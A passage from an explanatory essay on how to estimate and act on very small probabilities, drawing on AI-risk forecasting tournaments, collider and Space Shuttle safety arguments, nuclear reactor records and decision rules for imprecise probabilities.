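If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast the same kind of AI model improved, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

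The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' was 600,000. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain the experts' results in both AI and climate technology, even if they had no special insight into AI.

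Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The correlations between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their forecasts of long-range risk were all close to zero. The results so far give little support for trusting the superforecasters about extinction because they are good forecasters, or the experts because they did better on AI tests.

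The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave low chances of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though that group of experts had only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat the experts by being better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. Their better scores therefore don't show that they are better at predicting what AI will do.

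### Why a track record says little about tiny probabilities

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that people who forecast political events well tend to keep doing so. Such skill is easy to detect when events are fairly common, but harder when they are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many events a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and the true rate is 1%. Each event that happens favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1, while each event that doesn't happen favours the second by only 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1.

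To add up the evidence, take the logarithm of each ratio. The average gain per question for the first forecaster is:

0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln(20), or about 3. Reaching that total takes about 210 independent questions on average, and about two of the 210 events will happen. With so few events, luck matters a great deal. There is a 12% chance that none happens, in which case the record would favour the worse forecaster by almost 7 to 1.

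| True rate, and the better forecast | The worse forecast | Questions needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 21,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.0001% | 3,500 |

The last row uses the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on the tournament's only question about extinction from AI by 2030, and assumes that the experts are right. If humanity survives to 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by only 1.0002 to 1.

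Some scoring methods barely penalize large errors in small probabilities. Forecasting competitions often use the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If the true rate is 1%, someone who always says 1% has an average penalty of 0.00990, and someone who always says 0.1% has 0.00998. This tenfold error worsens the score by less than 1%. With a logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the averages are 0.056 and 0.070, a difference of 25%. But even a more sensitive score can't make up for the lack of evidence when the events being forecast never occur.

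Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that people can know some tiny probabilities very well. Any given set of numbers had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the UK lottery, and we know this because we understand the draw. When forecasters have neither a mechanism they understand nor a long record, they rely on judgement, which can fail badly when small probabilities come from many steps. Someone told that each of a machine's 100 parts has a 90% chance of working may guess that the machine is fairly reliable. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 38,000.

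*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

### Percentages or "1 in X"?

People also give very different answers when only the form of the question changes. In everyday life they often treat a tiny chance as zero, as Morris notes, but they tend to overestimate it when someone asks them to think about it, which a survey about human extinction does.

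The Institute asked some members of the public for the probability of extinction as a percentage, and others for odds in the form "1 in X". The answers given as odds were about six orders of magnitude lower, which is the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

The two versions seem to have differed in more than the answer format, since the odds version also came with examples of very unlikely events. These may have suggested that a sensible answer would be tiny. One reader of the Institute's announcement proposed swapping the examples to test this. People answering in percentages would first see that the lifetime risk of death by lightning is 0.0003%, and people answering in odds would first see that a die lands on five 1 time in 6. If the examples matter more than the format,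 the percentages should now be lower.

The employee thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be large. If changing the format lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000. As far as the tournament's reports show, nobody has published a test on experts that would settle this.

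The wording of the event can also mislead forecasters. For the world's population to fall below 5,000, about 99.99994% of people must die. A reader of Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had imagined the deaths of 99% or 99.99% instead. A sensible estimate for either of those events could be far too high for extinction.

Forecasters can reduce some of these errors by working in steps. They might first decide whether a probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 or between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, then pick a number within that range. Morris suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. This helps only if both risks cover the same period. For example, the lifetime risk of death by lightning is hard to compare directly with the chance of extinction in the next year.

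### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

Some analysts test their experts before using their answers. The best-known procedure comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. The analyst asks about quantities whose true values she knows or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

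Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values nine times, between the middle and highest values nine times, and above the highest value once.

| Where the truth fell | Ideal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lower half of the range | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Upper half of the range | 9 | 10 | 5 |
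| Above the highest value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | | 0.97 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The truth fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges half of the time, so B was far too confident. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain anything. Even if B's second score were twice A's, A would get more than 3,000 times as much weight as B. Analysts usually drop experts whose calibration score is below some limit and then take a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

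The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) relies more on discussion. Experts first study the question and privately give their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They then see one another's answers without names and discuss the reasons for the differences. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the group, and the organiser averages these estimates, often with equal weights.

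When people make their first estimates privately, a confident speaker can't set everyone's starting point, and discussion afterward can reveal that two people understood the question differently. But neither step corrects mistakes that the whole group shares. Goodwin and Wright make a similar point about Delphi, an older method in which experts exchange anonymous estimates and reasons over several rounds. Those reasons may all rest on the same false theory.

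Neither procedure was designed to test whether 1 in a million is more accurate than 1 in 1,000. Twenty questions can show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, but not how often something happens when that person gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Test questions for events that have never happened

Analysts could test people who forecast AI catastrophes with several kinds of question, though each tests only part of the skill. One kind is about the next few years, such as an AI model's test score or the number of serious incidents. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the tournament's short-range questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. Answers to such questions can't show who is right about 2100.

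Morris also proposes simulated worlds, in which the organisers know the true probability of a rare event because they built the world. Forecasters would see partial information, as in reality, and the organisers could check whether their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The small language models that Wu and Hilton ran billions of times could serve the same purpose, since their rare outputs have measured frequencies. But someone could learn to judge these systems well and still know little about how governments would respond to a real disaster.

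A third test checks whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other, which is possible without knowing the true probabilities. If someone gives engineered diseases a 1% chance of causing extinction and all diseases 0.5%, at least one figure must be wrong. Such checks can reveal careless thinking, but someone whose estimates of tiny risks were all 1,000 times too high could still pass most of them.

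### Averaging estimates that are far apart

When experts' estimates are far apart, the choice of average matters greatly, as the choice of reference class did for Freitas-Groff. Suppose two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.3%, and it would be zero if the second expert had said zero.

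Which is better depends on why the estimates differ. Suppose each expert has a different theory of AI, and we think each theory has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.01% ≈ 5%

An insurer with many independent contracts like this would lose money by charging for a risk of 0.3%. If both experts were instead estimating the same value, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the geometric mean would be the natural estimate, because their errors would tend to cancel when multiplied.

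The tournament's reports use the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers but can hide the views of a large minority. If 51 people say 0.01% and 49 say 10%, the median is 0.01% and the arithmetic mean is 4.9%.

### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

The same choice explains a surprisingly low estimate of AI risk. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about steps like Carlsmith's, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, but his headline figure is about 1.6%.

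He got this by simulation, with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%.

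Bates distrusts the arithmetic mean because low estimates in a chain reduce the overall probability more than high ones can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain doesn't raise the total. He also borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

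This is a good reason not to use an average to describe a typical case. But when we combine several possible values of a probability, such as the probability of catastrophe, we have to use the arithmetic mean. In the coin example, the chance that there are any aliens is 1 after heads and 0 after tails. The correct overall chance is 1/2, which is the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean is 0.

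The simulation doesn't lower the expected probability either. Suppose there are two steps, and for each step half the answers are 90% and half are 10%. The four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, which is the product of the average answers, 50% and 50%. Their geometric mean is 9%. Bates's computer also picked the answers for each step independently, so the arithmetic mean of its results should be close to 18.7%. The fall to 1.6% comes from summarizing them with a different average.

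Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% is the right figure for a bet, and that the simple mean and the median are both higher. He cares more about the spread of the 42 people's opinions, and recommends research into whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%, although a spread of opinions differs from a spread of possible worlds.

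Picking each step's answer independently also mixes the answers of people who disagree, whereas one person who thinks AI will be hard to control may give high answers at several steps. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and disease. If people who give high answers at one step similarly tend to give high answers at the others, multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the results will give a higher figure than 18.7%. When Bates asked his respondents directly for the overall probability, their average was 23.2%.

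## How far can a very small estimate be trusted?

Some of the methods above produce probabilities far too small to check against experience. The calculated chance that all three safeguards would fail together was 1 in a million, and one of Angell and colleagues' estimates for a harmful answer was 5 in 10^12. Such a number is right only if the reasoning behind it is right, and people make reasoning mistakes much more often than once in a million times.

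### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

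Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Among a billion such cases, a million would have flawed arguments, and about 1,000 of those would end in catastrophe. Only about one of the other 999 million would. The overall chance is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of 1 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

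With the same two assumptions about flaws, the calculated figure matters less and less as it gets smaller:

| Probability in the report | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

Doubt about the argument behind the report's estimate of 1 in a billion pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate that is very close to 1. Ord and colleagues agree that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

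### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three types. The theory may be wrong, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth had an error of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody knew yet that radioactive decay was producing more heat. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had an error in its model. The designers understood the physics but ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An error of calculation destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

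Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are in scientific papers. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they use studies of hospitals, where staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

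These comparisons are rough. A safety report on a famous experiment gets far more checking than a typical medical paper, although many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Flaws are common but rarely change the conclusion if every rounding mistake counts as one, and they are rarer if only errors that make the conclusion worthless count. The formula needs the same definition of "flawed" in both P(not A) and P(X | not A). Using the broad definition for the first and the narrow one for the second makes the result too high.

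### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. They worried that it would create a black hole or produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, often at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived. A 1999 paper used this kind of argument for the RHIC, an earlier American collider, and put the chance of dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

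After the RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored survivorship, the problem that Ćirković and colleagues later raised about asteroids and volcanoes. Their corrected analysis still put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year. This is a real example of experts missing a problem in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. (If Thomas is right about survivorship, the problem was less serious.)

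A 2008 safety analysis gave three arguments that black holes produced by the new collider would not be dangerous. First, several physical theories imply that they would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep any electric charge they had. Charged black holes from the collider could be dangerous only if those produced by cosmic rays were dangerous too, and those evidently are not. Third, if the black holes were stable and uncharged, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

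Ord and colleagues praise this approach but don't think it settles the matter. Suppose society would accept the collider if it caused at most 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say nobody should assume such a low value without a substantial argument.

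### What if the argument is flawed?

P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, has no base rate either. A person who knows nothing about it might set it at 50%. If safety arguments have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, every activity would then have at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying the world, however good the case for its safety.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their reasoning would prohibit even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer for the pencil, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk from a collider.

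It is more useful to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem if nobody had made the safety argument. If we find a mistake in a proof of safety, we should go back to whatever else we know, because the mistake is not itself evidence of danger. Sometimes we also know how similar cases turned out. Suppose regulators have approved 10,000 products, 1% of the safety arguments were seriously flawed, and no product caused a disaster. If each of the 100 products with flawed arguments had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, we would expect about 50 disasters, so 50% must be far too high.

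A new kind of experiment has no such record, so the value remains a judgement. In the first example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would lower the overall probability from 1 in a million to 2 in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that the true risk is 1 in a million, but it shows that a calculation alone can't establish a risk of 1 in a billion. Someone also has to defend a low value for P(X | not A) or show that a flaw is extremely unlikely.

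Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when the arguments fail, the possibility of flaws adds 1 in a billion to the risk, compared with 1 in a million for a single argument. But arguments, like safeguards, can share a weakness. If 10% of each argument's chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, and the added risk is about 1 in 10 million. A second argument from a different theory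 is therefore much more useful than a second calculation from the same one, though repeating the calculation can still catch arithmetic errors.

### The Space Shuttle

A few very low estimates can be compared with later accident records. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 (*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*).

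NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, with everyone on board, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. Both accidents fit the original definition of a loss, so a change in definition can't explain the difference.

The managers could have seen from the record of earlier rockets that their estimate of the risk was too low. Feynman reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought great care might reduce the rate to just below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

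NASA officials also misread a warning before a seal failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the rockets, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Since a seal in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials said the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that nobody fully understood them.

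The 1 in 100,000 figure was hardly the result of a careful calculation, so it is better evidence about overconfidence than about formal methods. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, show that formal predictions ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Using a later NASA model that includes what engineers learned from both accidents, they estimate in hindsight that the risk of the first flight was 1 in 12. Just before the Challenger flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found with the knowledge of the time.

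The hindsight figures are estimates too. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, there was only a 12% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would be safe. But Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found using the model that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents revealed them. This may explain why the safe flights were misleading.

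### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry once made the same calculation as for the three safeguards. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in a million per year, because a reactor had three major subsystems that would each fail once in 100 years. This leaves out the chance that one event disables several systems at once, as happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, exactly 12 would fail together about once in 85 billion years.

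The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its much more detailed *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. American reactors of the type it covered had then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Benjamin and colleagues give the study's estimate as one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. How well that estimate has held up depends on which reactors and accidents we count.

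| Record, to about 2012–2014 | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| World, major core melts, Fukushima counted once | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| World, including smaller melts, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 0.01% |
| The same, with three Fukushima reactors counted separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.0001% |

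The first row comes from the NRC and most closely matches what the study covered. Its only accident is Three Mile Island in 1979. The second row comes from Benjamin and colleagues and adds Fukushima and Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was outside the study's scope. The last two rows use Raju's list, which includes a French accident that melted 50 kg of fuel. The last row is useful for measuring accidents per reactor, but its final column is misleading because it treats three meltdowns with one cause as independent.

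The NRC defines core damage as less severe than core melt, so a count of either is not a fair test of a prediction about the other. It also objects to combining all the world's reactors, since designs and sites vary and operators have made many improvements. By the NRC's own statistical method, the single American accident is consistent with accident rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

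The 1975 estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of four to ten as Benjamin and colleagues suggest, but the American record alone isn't enough to prove it. According to the NRC's historical account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Benjamin and colleagues add that the study had not considered the poor control-room instruments, which kept the operators from understanding what was wrong.

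Raju mainly disputes a set of much lower figures for newer designs, from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. He argues that the worldwide accident record rules them out even if safety has improved greatly over time. The record certainly rules out such low figures for the reactors that produced it, but applying it to the new designs requires assuming that they are similar enough to those reactors, which their makers would dispute.

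Benjamin and colleagues conclude from evidence on rockets, reactors and other machines that the unknown or underestimated risks in a new system are often four or five times as large as the known ones, and can be nine times as large. They suggest adding a margin of that size, which would raise an estimate of 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,000. That fits the reactor record well. But the same margin would raise 1 in a billion only to about 1 in 200 million, and none of their evidence comes from systems anywhere near that safe. Ord and colleagues' formula gives a better warning about such low figures, because an unexpected route to disaster need not become rarer just because the calculated risk is smaller.

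### A harmful answer once in 200 billion

Angell and colleagues estimate that a model would give a harmful answer to a particular request 5 times in 10^12 attempts, or once in 200 billion. Their estimate depends most on the assumption that the unsafe copy they sampled from produces every important kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that this assumption is wrong. This is an invented figure but not an especially pessimistic one, given that Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which extend a straight line beyond the test queries, were wrong by more than a factor of ten 28% of the time. Suppose also that 10,000 ordinary answers to the request included no harmful ones. If the estimate from the copy is worthless, those answers are the evidence that remains, and Laplace's rule gives the next answer about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The overall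 probability is:

0.99 × (5 in 10^12) + 0.01 × (1 in 10,000) ≈ 1 in a million

This is 200,000 times the published estimate. Most probably the method worked and the model's real failure rate is tiny, but there is a small chance that the rate is far higher. So the result doesn't mean that the real rate is likely to be 1 in a million.

Drawing more answers from the copy would barely change the total. Drawing a million ordinary answers and finding none harmful would reduce the total to about 1 in 100 million, because that result would limit how common harmful answers could be if the method had failed. A developer can do this for answers to one request, but has no comparable way to limit the chance of a catastrophe if the argument against it is wrong.

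## What should a decision-maker do with such an estimate?

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent an accident that costs 1,000 units. Based on the evidence, the chance of the accident is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Without the safeguard, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its chance) is between 0.1 and 10 units, so the safeguard may be worth anywhere from a tenth of its price to ten times that. It breaks even if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

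Someone with a single probability only has to compare it with 1 in 1,000, but it isn't obvious which number in a range to use. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which makes the safeguard worth about 5 units. The geometric mean is exactly 1 in 1,000, which makes buying and not buying equally good.

### Rules for ranges

Several rules work directly with a credal set, the set of all distributions compatible with the evidence. They agree when one option is better than another under every distribution in the set. A safeguard that cost 0.05 units would be worth buying at any chance in the range, and one that cost 20 units would not be worth buying at any of them. The rules can disagree when the safeguard costs between 0.1 and 10 units.

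Maximin expected value means choosing the option whose worst-case expected value is highest. Buying the safeguard costs 1 unit whatever the chance of an accident, while not buying it has an expected cost of up to 10. A person who follows maximin therefore buys it.

E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Buying is best if the chance is above 1 in 1,000 and not buying is best if it is below, so both are permissible. Maximality, which Walley seems to favour, drops an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, so maximality also permits both here.

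A third option separates them. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs 0.6 units and prevents half of the loss.

| Option | Expected cost if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Half safeguard | 0.65 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Full safeguard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half safeguard doesn't have the lowest expected cost at any probability in the range, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it because it beats the full safeguard at the low end of the range and beats no safeguard at the high end. Maximin again selects the full safeguard.

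Maximin can even select an option that E-admissibility excludes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The options are a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain payment of 0.4. The chance of the event is between 25% and 75%. Each ticket's expected value could be as low as 0.25, so maximin selects the certain payment. But whatever the chance is, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the certain payment is never best.

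Having more options doesn't necessarily produce a single best choice. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The decision rule called maximality leaves four of the bets as acceptable choices, and E-admissibility leaves three.

Maximin always gives an answer, but that answer depends on only one end of the range. In the safeguard example, it justifies paying up to 10 units. Raising the upper limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would increase that to 100, even if the evidence for lower figures were as good as before. Maximin doesn't always favour safety measures. If the safeguard's cost were uncertain and could be as high as 20 units, the worst case would be worse with the safeguard than without it.

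E-admissibility and maximality use the whole range, but they often leave the decision-maker with several options. Levi therefore added tests, such as how secure each remaining option is. If the most secure option is the one with the best worst case, this test also favours the full safeguard.

### Passing up a certain gain

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that no rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities is acceptable. Elga imagines someone who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets about rain, one right after the other.

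| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

If the probability of rain is p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is attractive when p is below 60%, and Bet B when p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone who assigns a single probability to rain will accept at least one bet.

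Now suppose the person's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing each bet when it is offered, so the person may refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga considers refusing both irrational.

Elga also rejects several repairs. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but this would give them exact betting prices, and people adopt ranges because they think the evidence doesn't support exact numbers. They could narrow the range after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or they could follow a rule that anyone who refuses Bet A must accept Bet B. Elga objects that once Bet A is gone, the possible winnings from Bet B are the same as if Bet A had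 never been offered, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

One reply is that maximin avoids the problem if the person thinks ahead. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too, because its worst case is a loss, and they will end up with nothing. Knowing this, they should accept Bet A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this works for any range, provided the person is sure they will remember their first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally the second time. He also proves that E-admissibility and maximality still permit refusing both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes his argument.

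But maximin can also have an odd result, as Elga notes, because it can require people to pay to avoid information. In the earlier example of the friend who tosses a fair coin, suppose you can bet on the toss, winning $15 if the coin landed heads and losing $10 if it landed tails. The bet is worth $2.50. Once your friend says whether the coin "matches" the unknown claim, your probability of heads will range from 0 to 1. Under maximin you will then refuse the bet, because if the probability is 0 you are certain to lose. You know this in advance, so by the same rule you should pay up to $2.50 not to hear the remark.

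Bradley and Steele (2014) reply instead, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, they prefer rules that permit people to avoid free information over rules that require them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a problem with decision rules would not show that ranges describe belief badly. Similarly, people struggle to choose consistently between goods they can't compare, but this doesn't prove that all goods are comparable.

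The problem largely disappears if someone can decide about both bets at once. Accepting both is better than refusing both, whatever the probability, so maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all rule out refusing both. An organisation that uses probability ranges should therefore review related safety measures together, because it might reject each one separately even when the package is certain to be worthwhile.

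### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 contains no extremely small probabilities. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in a billion chance of losing 10^15 units. The expected loss is a million units, so someone who maximizes expected value should accept a certain loss of up to a million units to prevent it.

This treats a very unlikely disaster like any other risk, but it makes the decision depend on the least reliable number. If the chance were really 1 in a trillion, the safeguard would be worth only 1,000 units, and there is hardly any evidence we could use to distinguish that chance from the earlier figure. Anyone can also make a speculative danger seem more important by claiming that even more is at stake. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it. Pascal used the same reasoning in his wager, arguing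 that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the possible reward is infinite.

One alternative is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. This prevents the least credible dangers from dominating every decision, but the result depends on how someone divides up the risks. If an accident can happen in 1,000 separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, the rule ignores them all, although the total chance is about 1 in 2,000. Repeated risks can create the same problem. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would look pointless to someone who considered one hour at a time, but aircraft fly for many millions of hours.

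Applying the threshold to the total chance from all causes over a long period helps, but someone still has to choose the period. The value of preventing a loss also jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in a million, preventing a loss of 10^15 units is worth about a billion units if its chance is just above the threshold, and nothing if it is just below.

A third approach is to limit how much any single outcome can count. If no loss counts for more than 10,000 units, preventing a 1 in a billion chance of a loss is worth at most 0.00001 units, however large the loss. The drawback is that all outcomes beyond the limit count the same. Suppose the limit is a million deaths. A 49% chance of killing 8 billion people then counts as 490,000 deaths, while a 50% chance of killing a million counts as 500,000. A decision-maker following this rule would choose the 49% chance of killing everyone.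 Making the value level off gradually removes the sharp limit, but similar choices arise where larger losses count for barely more than smaller ones.

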